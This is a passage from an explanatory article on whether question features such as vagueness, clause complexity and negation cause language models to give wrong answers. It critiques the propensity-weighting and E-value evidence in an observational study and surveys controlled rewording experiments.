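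But a confounder present in every dataset will produce the same sign in each. In the first example, where jargon has no effect, half of the questions were about obscure facts and the odds ratio was 2.8. It would be 2.3 if 20% of the questions were about obscure facts, and 2.0 if 80% were. A researcher who saw odds ratios of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.8 in three benchmarks might well call the result robust. Tu and colleagues warn that the wrong statistical model can give "consistent, replicable, yet erroneous results". Mistakes by the tagger or the judge would also recur, since the same tagger and judge were used on every benchmark.

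Leaving out datasets also doesn't test the choice of features, because the feature list stays the same each time. Adjusting for the other features reversed the sign for query-scenario mismatch.

A more informative check is to look where a suspected confounder should have little influence. In the extractive format the passage contains the answer, so whether the model has learned an obscure fact shouldn't matter much. Watson and colleagues report that lack of specificity becomes steadily more common from Safe to Risky questions, and they don't list it among the features whose trend reverses between formats. If the pattern holds for extractive questions, obscure facts are unlikely to be the main explanation. Explanations that apply even with a passage would remain possible, such as a reference answer that fits only one reading of a vague question.

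## Can statistical adjustment recover the cause?

Besides fitting the regression, Watson and colleagues estimated how much each feature raises the chance of a Risky label among otherwise comparable questions. They used inverse probability weighting, which medical researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect from patient records when the treatment wasn't randomly assigned. Here the treatment is a feature such as lack of specificity.

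### Weighting questions by their propensity

A question's propensity score is the probability that it has a feature, given the other things recorded about it. Watson and colleagues estimated these scores with a separate logistic regression for each feature, using the other tags, the dataset and the task format.

Suppose a question is vague but has a propensity of only 0.1. For every vague question like it, there are nine similar questions that are specific. The method counts the vague question ten times to represent all ten. In general, a question with the feature gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, and a question without it gets 1 divided by (1 − propensity). *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* calls the result a "pseudosample" in which the two groups are balanced on everything the researchers measured.

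The estimated effect is the difference between two weighted averages:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i T_iO_i/\hat\pi_i}{\sum_i T_i/\hat\pi_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-T_i)O_i/(1-\hat\pi_i)}{\sum_i (1-T_i)/(1-\hat\pi_i)}$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if question $i$ has the feature and 0 if not, $O_i$ is the outcome (1 for Risky, 0 otherwise), and $\hat\pi_i$ is the estimated propensity.

Take 2,000 invented questions that differ only in format and vagueness:

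| | Vague | Risky | Specific | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive | 400 | 240 (60%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| Extractive | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Together | 500 | 260 (52%) | 1,500 | 330 (22%) |

Without weighting, vague questions are Risky 30 percentage points more often than specific ones. The propensity is 0.4 for abstractive questions and 0.1 for extractive ones, so the vague questions get weights of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 1/0.1 = 10. Their weighted total is 2,000 questions, of which 240 × 2.5 + 20 × 10 = 800 are Risky, or 40%. The same calculation for the specific questions gives 240/0.6 + 90/0.9 = 500 out of 2,000, or 25%. The weighted difference is 15 points, the average of the gaps within the two formats (20 and 10). The other 15 points of the original gap came from format.

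Watson and colleagues also used stratification. They sorted the questions by propensity into ten groups of equal size, compared questions with and without the feature within each group, and averaged the ten differences.

### Three assumptions

A weighted difference estimates a causal effect only under three conditions, which the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

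Exchangeability means that nothing unmeasured influences both the feature and the outcome. In the example, weighting removed the effect of format because the table included format. If vague questions were also more often about obscure facts, and nobody had recorded that, the 15 points would still include some of the effect of obscurity.

Positivity, or overlap, means that comparable questions exist both with and without the feature. If every question of some kind were vague, there would be no specific ones to compare them with, and weighting could not make up for the missing questions.

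Consistency means that having the feature is one well-defined thing. In medicine, the dose and length of treatment should be unambiguous, as *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome* explains. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses a well-known problem case, obesity. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of a lower body mass index is too vague to estimate, because exercise and liposuction could both lower it but might affect mortality differently. The paper objects that this argument would rule out many conditions epidemiologists have successfully studied as causes.

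Lack of specificity, like obesity, can be reduced in several ways that may have different effects. Adding a date, choosing between two readings and stating the task could each remove the tag. The estimate averages over whatever kinds of vagueness the benchmarks contain. That average may be fine for deciding whether vagueness in general matters, but it is a poor guide to the effect of any particular edit.

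### The estimates

The table gives estimates for the features with the largest effects and for two others relevant to Watson and colleagues' advice. The estimates are changes in the chance of Risky, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of all questions with a propensity between 5% and 95%, the paper's measure of overlap.

| Feature | Weighting | Stratification | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
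| Lack of specificity | +21.2 | +19.9 | 81% |
| Clause complexity | +10.3 | +8.3 | 97% |
| Anaphora | +5.9 | +7.1 | 92% |
| Query-scenario mismatch | +3.9 | +1.2 | 49% |
| Polysemous words | +1.4 | +1.6 | 100% |
| Contextual constraints | 0.0 | +0.3 | 98% |
| Superlatives | −3.2 | −2.5 | 89% |

Lack of specificity again has by far the largest estimate. Its odds ratio of 2.38 in the regression would raise a 27.5% chance of Risky by 20 points, almost exactly what the two methods give. For clause complexity, the regression would predict a rise of about 13 points, so adjusting for dataset and format again seems to have removed some of its association. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, though, because the regression and the weighting rely on the same tags and would share most confounders.

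*Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies* warns that very large weights can make this kind of estimate unreliable. Watson and colleagues limited propensities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so a single question could still count as 1,000 questions. For lack of specificity, about 19% of questions have propensities outside the 5% to 95% range, but stratification, which doesn't use these weights, gives nearly the same estimate. For query-scenario mismatch, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of three, so that result deserves little trust.

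### Why five features have no estimate

Watson and colleagues gave no estimate for answerability, negation, subjectivity, intention grounding or excessive details, because the overlap for these features was between 13% and 34%.

This is a real obstacle for answerability. About 93% of questions have the tag, so if it were assigned at random, every question would have a propensity of 93% and the overlap would be 100%. The actual overlap is 34%, which means that the other tags, the dataset and the format almost determine whether most questions are answerable. The tagger's rules make this likely, since they exclude requests for an opinion. Few unanswerable questions otherwise resemble the answerable ones.

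Negation also has an overlap of 34%, but the measure is misleading for a feature found in only 4.3% of questions. If negation were assigned at random, as in an ideal experiment, every question would have a propensity of 4.3%, which is below the 5% limit. The overlap would then be zero, even though the comparison would be perfect. Subjectivity and excessive details are also too rare for this measure, and intention grounding, at 96%, is too common. With nearly 16,000 negated questions, an estimate for negation might well have been possible, and the lack of one is not evidence that negation is harmless.

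### Recorded labels or predictions?

In the paper's appendix, the outcome $O_i$ can be either the recorded label (Risky or not) or the fitted model's predicted chance of Risky. The paper doesn't specify which produced the published estimates.

If Watson and colleagues used the recorded labels, the weighting estimates help check the regression, which assumes a particular formula for how features combine to produce risk. Weighting requires only a good model of which questions have the feature, so similar results from both methods would suggest that the regression's formula isn't badly wrong.

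If the estimates were calculated from the regression's predictions, they mostly convert its weights into percentage points. A large weight would then produce a large "effect" even if the predictions were poor, and any error in the regression would carry over to the estimates.

The outcome was probably not the prediction from the regression without dataset and format. In that regression, the weight for anaphora is 0.214, which can raise a predicted chance by at most 5.3 points (from 47.3% to 52.7%), and both published estimates for anaphora are higher than that. Query-scenario mismatch has a negative weight in the same regression but positive estimates here. The outcome could still be the prediction from the fuller regression, whose weights appear only in a chart.

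(This check isn't conclusive. The propensity model appears to include only the yes/no tags, without question length or the three grammar counts, and differences in those could also push an estimate past the limit.)

### What the adjustment leaves out

The weighting balances the other tags, the dataset and the format. It doesn't balance how obscure the requested fact is or how many steps the answer needs, because the data include neither measure. It also can't balance how often a question and its answer appeared in the model's training text.

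Adjustment may also balance the wrong variables. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, recommend adjusting for variables that precede the exposure and affect the exposure, the outcome or both. If two variables are measured at the same time, it can be hard to tell whether one is a confounder or a consequence of the other. In that case, they advise researchers to consider reporting results with and without the doubtful variable.

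All of a question's features arise when somebody writes it, so this problem affects nearly every tag. For example, adjusting for answerability may remove part of the harm of vagueness from the estimate. But the fact a person is asking about exists before the question, so its obscurity would be an obvious thing to adjust for if the data recorded it.

Adjusting for the full text of the question uses much more information than adjusting for 17 tags, but it creates an overlap problem because the text also determines whether the feature is present. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that, given the whole text, the propensity is always 0 or 1, so there is no overlap. According to *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), even when the effect can be estimated in principle, adjusting for too much irrelevant text makes the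 overlap so poor in practice that estimates become very imprecise.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats this as a trade-off. A richer description of the rest of the text leaves out fewer confounders but reduces overlap. Watson and colleagues' tags describe the text coarsely, which is partly why most of the overlap figures are so high. An overlap of 100% for polysemous words shows that the other tags don't predict polysemy very well, but questions with and without polysemous words could still differ in other ways.

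### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Researchers can't adjust for something they didn't measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a simple measure of this, the E-value. It uses risk ratios, which compare chances directly instead of odds. If the estimated risk ratio is $RR$, then

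$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

A confounder could account for the whole association if its risk ratios with the feature and with the outcome were each at least $E$. If one were below $E$, the other would have to be above it.

In one example, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants, but the study hadn't recorded whether the mothers smoked. The E-value is 7.2, which means that to account for the entire difference, smoking would have to make such deaths about seven times as likely and be about seven times as common among the mothers who used formula.

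Watson and colleagues don't report E-values, but their figures allow a rough calculation. About 31.3% of all questions are Risky and 17.9% are vague. If vagueness adds 21.2 percentage points to the chance that a question is Risky, and adds about the same for every kind of question, then that chance is 27.5% without vagueness (31.3 − 0.179 × 21.2) and 48.7% with it. The risk ratio is therefore 48.7/27.5, or about 1.8. The other rows are calculated the same way from the weighting estimates.

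| Feature | Chance of Risky without it | With it | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 27.5% | 48.7% | 1.77 | 2.9 |
| Clause complexity | 29.6% | 39.9% | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| Anaphora | 30.0% | 35.9% | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| Polysemous words | 30.7% | 32.1% | 1.05 | 1.3 |

The stratified estimates give slightly lower E-values for the first two, 2.8 and 1.9. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals for these estimates, but with this many questions, sampling error is probably too small to matter much.

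VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, reject any general cut-off and suggest comparing an E-value with the variables that a study did measure. Here, abstractive questions are Risky 5.6 times as often as extractive ones, so strong influences on wrong answers clearly exist in this data. That makes an E-value of 2.9 less reassuring than it would be in biomedical and social research, where VanderWeele and Ding note that two- or threefold effects are not particularly common.

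Obscurity seems to be a strong influence too, though usually not quite that strong. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer texts about popular and rare subjects. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on the popular ones and 0.50 to 0.63 on the rare ones, so its share of errors roughly doubled. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the small open model Llama 3 8B got 95% of answers wrong for the least popular subjects and 48% for the most popular, also a factor of two. The failure rates for Gemini 3 Pro, about 40% on the least-viewed facts and 16% on the most-viewed, differ by a factor of 2.5.

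Other tests found a much weaker link between popularity and accuracy. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models to match medical terms to standard codes and found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 was more accurate about popular subjects, but GPT-5.4 was less accurate about them (62% of its statements were correct, against 69% for the least popular subjects). *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists. When at least one was very famous, the error rate fell by about half in one GPT setting (from 10.9% to 5.1%) but by only about a quarter in one DeepSeek setting (from 38.4% to 27.8%).

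So a factor of 2.5 is a fairly generous guess for obscurity. VanderWeele and Ding's formula for the largest possible bias shows what else would be needed:

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD}\,RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD}+RR_{EU}-1}$$

$RR_{UD}$ is how many times obscurity multiplies the chance of Risky, and $RR_{EU}$ is how many times as common obscurity is among questions with the feature as among those without it. Obscurity can explain the whole association only if $B$ is at least as large as the estimated risk ratio. If $RR_{UD}$ is 2.5, obscure facts would have to be at least 3.6 times as common among vague questions as among specific ones with similar tags.

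Even this is a best case for the confounder. If 50% of questions about obscure facts and 20% of the others were Risky, obscurity would have to be about 71 percentage points more common among vague questions than among the rest to account for all 21.2 points. It is hard to believe that, for example, 91% of vague questions and only 20% of the rest are about obscure facts. A more believable split of 40% and 20% would account for only 6 of the 21 points.

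The estimate for clause complexity is much more vulnerable to confounding. A confounder with the same effect on errors could account for the whole estimate of 8 to 10 points if it were only about 34 points more common among questions with complex clauses, such as 54% against 20%. The number of steps an answer needs could easily meet that condition, even among questions from the same dataset.

These calculations consider one confounder at a time. VanderWeele and Mathur warn that when three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured, the data probably can't give a reasonable estimate. Obscurity, the number of steps and exposure in training are already three such confounders, although they overlap.

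The E-value also covers only confounding. Adjustment cannot remove the Risky labels that vague questions get when the judge rejects answers that are true under a different reading of the question. The estimate for lack of specificity is probably too large to be due to obscurity alone, but it is unknown how much of it reflects false statements.

### Causal advice with a non-causal disclaimer

In their results, Watson and colleagues call tightening specificity and simplifying clauses the "clearest, overlap-supported path" to reducing risk. They add that answerability and intention grounding "cannot be treated as causal toggles" because of limited overlap, which suggests that features with good overlap can be. But overlap is only one of the three conditions, and it does not rule out unmeasured confounders.

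The paper says in its limitations section that the overlap checks provide "at best, quasi-causal evidence" and that the correlations "should not be interpreted as evidence of causality". "Quasi-causal" is fair if it means the estimates would be causal under assumptions that nobody has verified. A caption mentions sensitivity analyses for the features with limited overlap, but the paper doesn't report any.

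The paper then gives three rules for rewriting questions, and the adjusted estimates support some better than others. The first is to add a time, place or entity. The 21-point estimate for lack of specificity supports this rule, but the tag for contextual constraints shows almost no effect of its own. The second is to state the question's purpose. This rule concerns intention grounding, one of the two features that the paper says can't be treated as causal. The third is to clarify words that have several senses, which has an estimated benefit of about 1.5 points even if all of it is causal. None of the rules is to simplify clauses, although that has the second-largest estimate.

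## What happens when the wording is changed on purpose?

The most direct way to find out whether wording causes wrong answers is to change the wording and ask again. Researchers can ask a language model both versions of a question in separate conversations, as often as they like. Medical researchers can't give one patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment, so they see only one of the two outcomes.

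The ideal test uses two versions of a question that differ in one property and have the same correct answer. For example, "Which US president was born in Hawaii?" could become "Which US president was born in Hawaii, a state with eight main islands?" Let $w_{i1}$ be the share of wrong answers to question $i$ with the extra detail and $w_{i0}$ the share without it. Over $n$ questions, the estimated effect is

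$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_{i1}-w_{i0}).$$

An obscure topic is equally obscure in both versions, so it can't create a difference between them, even if nobody measured it.

The strength of the evidence depends on both the number of questions and the number of answers collected for each version. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time in either wording, and it answers each version once, one answer will be right and the other wrong 48% of the time by chance. A single wrong answer that becomes right after a rewrite is therefore very weak evidence that the wording caused the change. The average can also hide real effects, since an edit that helps on half of the questions and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero.

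### Which edits leave the answer alone?

| Property | Possible edit | Same correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | add a fact with no bearing on the answer | Yes |
| Clause order | move "after Oasis split up" from the start of a question to the end | Yes |
| Rare word | "myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | Yes |
| Specificity | add "in cinemas" to "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" | Only for one reading |
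| Negation | remove "not" from "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" | No |
| Answerability | "Will Stock X crash next month?" becomes "Did it crash last month?" | No |
| False premise | "Why did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" becomes "Why did he lose?" | No |

For the last four properties, a change in accuracy could simply mean that the new question is easier. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem. For specificity, they can decide in advance which reading the person intends, as in the clarification experiments. For negation, they can express the same meaning with and without a "not".

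Telling whether a false premise misled a model or the model lacked the fact requires a different comparison, in which the model is also asked about the premise directly. If a model explains why Napoleon won at Waterloo, it may not know that he lost. But if it also answers "no" to "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?", it knows he lost, and the wording of the other question must have misled it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) cites Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026) for the finding that models are prone to accepting false presuppositions. The earlier test with nonexistent software packages also suggests this.

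### Does a "not" mislead current models?

Early language models handled negation badly. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Kassner and Schütze (2020) had models fill in a missing word, the models often failed to distinguish a statement from its negation. Truong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation problems. According to Hasan and colleagues, the larger models were no better at noticing a negation and sometimes worse, and only training to follow instructions helped.

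Newer models still often give the same answer after a question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into items from six benchmarks, giving 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" When its original answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it for the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

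Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the models had just given the right capital and almost any other city would have been a correct answer. But hardly anyone asks what isn't the capital of India, and a model could reasonably treat the "not" as a typo. The experiment shows that models often fail to act on a negation in such a question, but it doesn't show that they would misread a more ordinary question like "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?"

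Hasan and colleagues changed the wording of questions without changing the correct answer. They gave 29 models short problems about probability, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there, and turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", while others used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

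A model that was merely confused by a yes-or-no question would score about 50%. A score of 17.5% means that it is consistently answering something else, and it is easy to see what. "Is it not correct that she might be there?" can be a way of asking for agreement, like "She might be there, mightn't she?" Under that reading the right answers reverse, and Sonnet's accuracy becomes 82.5%, slightly higher than its score with "incorrect" or "invalid". Opus's becomes 79.2%, which is also slightly higher. For these two models, the whole drop could come from taking the question in its other ordinary sense. (This doesn't work for every model. Gemma 4 31B scored 91.5% with "incorrect" or "invalid", and would score only 63% with "not" even under the friendlier reading.)

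Zhan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing instructions whose meaning is hard to dispute. They set 100 short tasks, each requiring an exact word count, and phrased that requirement in several ways. The table shows how often eleven models met it, over three attempts per task.

| Instruction, for a target of eight words | Met the target |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words." | 49.5% |
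| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." | 28.9% |

The direct negation lowered the score by about 10 points, so wording has a causal effect here. But the second and third instructions each contain two negative expressions and barely lowered the score. A tag that records only whether a sentence contains a negation would put the best and nearly the worst of these instructions in the same group. The errors are failures to follow an instruction rather than false statements, so the effect may differ in size on factual questions.

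Reasoning before answering seems to help with negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas in affirmative and negated forms. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first was 57% less sensitive to the negation than the version that doesn't. But even the best reasoning models had trouble with more complex negations.

### A cause without a mechanism

Experiments like these can show that a "not" leads to wrong answers, but we can't tell from the answers alone what goes wrong inside the model. The model might not detect the word, or it might detect it too weakly to change its answer.

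In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of six open models. They used 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each sentence had one correct and one wrong continuation. The models preferred the correct one for 92% to 97% of the affirmative sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

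Adding the negation still shifted the model's preference towards the correct continuation in 95% to 98% of pairs, but not always far enough for the model to prefer it. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention, the part of a model that carries information between words, in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, each word could draw only on itself and on a marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. The later layers had apparently been promoting words that often go with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of what came before it. The reported gains are somewhat inflated because the layer was chosen for working best on those same sentences.

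Yoon and colleagues also found that models still respond to negation when they fail, but more weakly. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, they tracked one attention head that normally draws on the words carrying the answer, such as "Spain" in a question about its capital. Negation cut the share of that head's attention on those words from 36% to 9% when the model handled it correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when the model failed. In the failed cases, doubling the change that negation makes in a selected set of neurons made the model abandon its original answer about 41% of the time.

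The two papers disagree about how models find a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model mainly builds a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". According to Yoon and colleagues, the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a default answer from the same category, such as Paris for capitals. That would explain why models fail more often when the default is the answer they should avoid. The disagreement may come from the prompts, since a gas has only a few alternatives, which follow from its meaning, while Madrid has many.

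A person who only wants better answers can rephrase "do not use more or fewer than" without knowing the mechanism, which matters more to someone who wants to fix the model. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to make larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of correct answers that it changed when the question was negated rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. Both groups traced these mechanisms in fairly small open models, and GPT-5.6 may fail for other reasons.

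### How much does an ordinary rewording matter?

Many wording changes have little effect on average. Hasan and colleagues began their affirmative questions in five ways, including "Is it true that", "Is it correct that" and "Does it follow that", and average accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 71.4%. When they replaced the party with a meeting or another similar event, a typical model's accuracy differed by 3.4 points between the best and worst events. Replacing the letters X and Y with people's names from any of seven groups of nationalities changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points for 23 of the 29 models.

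Other researchers have reported far larger effects, but some of these come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of the instructions around each question. The versions differed in phrasing and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a common automatic scoring method. This method checks which option the model assigns the highest probability instead of reading the model's written answer, and that option can depend heavily on the format.

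When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The four open models also kept nearly the same ranking across versions, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful automatic method worked just as well. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy was stable even without a judge.

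Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve versions. For 27% of the questions, the same model was right with some versions and wrong with others, even though the researchers had set the models to always choose the most probable next word. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The gains and losses cancel out in the average, but a person who asks a question once may get a wrong answer that a different version would have avoided.

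The study also varied the instructions and left the questions unchanged, so it can't rule out effects of the features that Watson and colleagues measured. Cho and colleagues did paraphrase the questions, which made almost no difference to average accuracy.

Models that judge answers can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two responses was better, using two sets of instructions with the same meaning. The preferred response differed between the two sets for two of ten questions with GPT-4o mini and three of ten with GPT-4.1 mini. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking one against a reference answer. Still, the result is a good reason to use the same judging instructions for both versions of a question.

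### One edit, several changes

Rewriting "Answer using exactly eight words" as "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" makes the instruction negative. It also makes it longer and moves the number to the end. Zhan and colleagues separated some of these changes with two further instructions that contain no negation, tested on nine of the models:

| Instruction | Met the target |
|---|---|
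| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

A positive instruction with the number at the end did almost as badly as the "avoid" version, which suggests that negative wording doesn't account for the whole 21-point drop. The controls don't show exactly how much of the drop is due to negation, because the third instruction also differs from the last in other ways.

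Researchers who need thousands of edits usually have a language model make them, which introduces unintended changes. In Cho and colleagues' counting example, Expand made the question more complex but also clarified the ambiguous limits of the range. The clearer limits probably led to the correct count, but the example alone can't show which change was responsible.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel such side effects by rewriting each text twice. They developed it for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. In one test, they wanted to know whether a reward model cares if a film review starts with a vowel. It shouldn't, but they made the test harder by adding typos only to the reviews that did. The method has three steps:

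1. GPT-4o rewrites each review so that it no longer starts with a vowel, or so that it does if it didn't before.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to restore the original property.
3. The researchers compare the scores of the two rewritten versions and ignore the original.

One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began "Great to see some" and the second began "It was great to see some". Both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

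The same idea could be applied to questions. Let $R(q,1)$ be a rewrite of question $q$ with complex clauses, $R(q,0)$ a rewrite without them, and $w$ the share of wrong answers. For a question that starts out complex, the estimated effect of the complexity is

$$\delta = w\big(R(R(q,0),1)\big) - w\big(R(q,0)\big).$$

If GPT-4o replaces rare words whenever it rewrites a question, it will do so in both versions and the effect will cancel out. Averaging $\delta$ over questions that are already complex measures the effect of simplifying them. This effect can differ from that of making simple questions complex, and is more useful to anyone designing a rewriting tool.

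The method is guaranteed to work only under two assumptions, and both are doubtful for questions. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for corrected typos but not for specificity, where one direction adds information and the other removes it. The second is that the side effects add the same amount to the outcome whether or not the feature is present. This can't hold exactly for error rates, since the error rate can't rise on a question that a model always gets wrong.

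Rewriting twice also can't repair a question whose meaning has changed. If the first rewrite drops "in cinemas" from a question about a film's release, the second can't restore it. The loss affects both versions equally, but the reference answer may no longer fit either. Researchers would have to check that the original answer is still correct for each rewrite, and drop any rewrite where it isn't.

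### Estimating effects without an experiment

Sometimes researchers cannot repeat an event with different wording. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) asked whether polite complaints to a US financial regulator get faster responses. They could not resend an old complaint in a ruder form, so they had to adjust for everything else in its text.

The property a writer intends can differ from the one a reader perceives. A writer may mean to be polite, for example, but the reader's response depends on how polite the text seems. The same is true of questions to a language model. Someone who writes "Mercury" and means the planet may think the question is specific when it is ambiguous to the model. Advice to "be specific" changes only what people try to do, so it could have a smaller effect than a program that edits the text directly.

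Their method, TextCause, works as follows:

1. A word list or a classifier labels each text as having the property or not.
2. A second classifier learns from these labels and adds texts that the first step missed.
3. A small language model learns to predict the outcome from the text, with separate predictions for texts with and without the property.
4. For every text, the model predicts both outcomes, and the average difference is the estimated effect.

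Like weighting, this requires overlap and no unmeasured confounders. It gives the effect of the writer's choice only if the reader perceives the property as the writer intended. Pryzant and colleagues also prove that, after full adjustment for the text, mistakes in the labels shrink the estimate but don't reverse it, as long as the labels are better than chance and the true effect has the same sign for every text. If 10% of the texts with the label lack the property and 10% of those without the label have it, a true effect of 20 points will be estimated as 16.

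To test the method, they took 17,000 Amazon music reviews and simulated clicks, so they knew the true effect of a positive review. Across eight scenarios, TextCause was off by an average of 0.37 percentage points, while a plain comparison was off by 3.58. In a harder case, the true effect was −15 points and an estimate based on a word list was +6.3. TextCause gave +0.5, which is much closer but would still lead a reader to think there was no effect. All the methods became unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate. Watson and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their tags, so it is unclear whether a method like this would work on their data.

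On the real complaints, the estimated benefit of politeness was 3 points without adjustment and 10 with TextCause, and nobody knows the true figure. With a language model, testing a few thousand edited questions would settle such a disagreement.

### Do the experiments agree with the weights?

The table's second column gives the odds ratios from Watson and colleagues' observational data, and the third gives odds ratios calculated from the accuracies in the experiments.

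| Feature | Observational odds ratio | Experimental evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1.36 | 1.5 for "do not use more or fewer"; 2.2 for "not" instead of "incorrect" or "invalid" | Same direction, but varies greatly with the form |
| Named entities | 1.01 | names instead of X and Y: small changes for most models | Agree |
| Length | 0.81 | 1.3 for a longer positive instruction | Disagree |
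| Clause complexity | 1.76 | simplifying questions barely changed average accuracy | Probably disagree |
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | added details raised accuracy in some tests and not in others | Unclear, since the details change the question |
| Rare words | 1.10 | naming or describing a subject made no clear difference | Compatible, but no test of synonyms |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | none of these experiments isolates them | Open |
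| Presupposition | 1.06 | models often accept false premises | Not comparable, as the tag covers true premises too |
| Answerability | 0.33 | no edit can change it and keep the answer | Not testable this way |

The experimental and observational figures on negation agree less closely than they appear to. The experimental figures come from word counts and logic puzzles, and the larger one may mostly reflect a second reading of the question. The observational figure describes answers to paraphrases that may have lost the "not".

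The disagreement on length is easier to explain. The weight on length in the observational data largely reflects the benefit of having a passage, but lengthening an instruction without adding information gives the model nothing useful.

In the adjusted observational estimate, complex clauses raise the chance of a Risky label by about 10 points, and 16% of questions have them. If Simplify had removed an effect of that size, average accuracy should have risen by about 1.6 points, but it rose by only 0.1. This makes it more likely that complex clauses are mostly a sign that a question needs several facts. It doesn't rule out an effect, because Cho and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, and some of the simplified versions may have lost details.

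A proper test would need only about 20,000 answers. Researchers could take 1,000 questions with complex clauses, make a complex and a simple rewrite of each question, and sample ten answers to each rewrite. This would measure the average effect to within 2 or 3 points. Testing six paraphrases of every question in the original collection would take 2.2 million answers, more than 100 times as many.

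## How well can wrong answers be predicted from the question, and when is prediction enough?

Search engines had a similar problem long before chatbots did. Some queries return mostly irrelevant documents, and an engine that could identify them in advance could handle them differently, for example by adding related words or asking the user for more detail. *Juru at TREC 2004* (2004) describes earlier work that predicted each query's difficulty to decide whether to add words to it.

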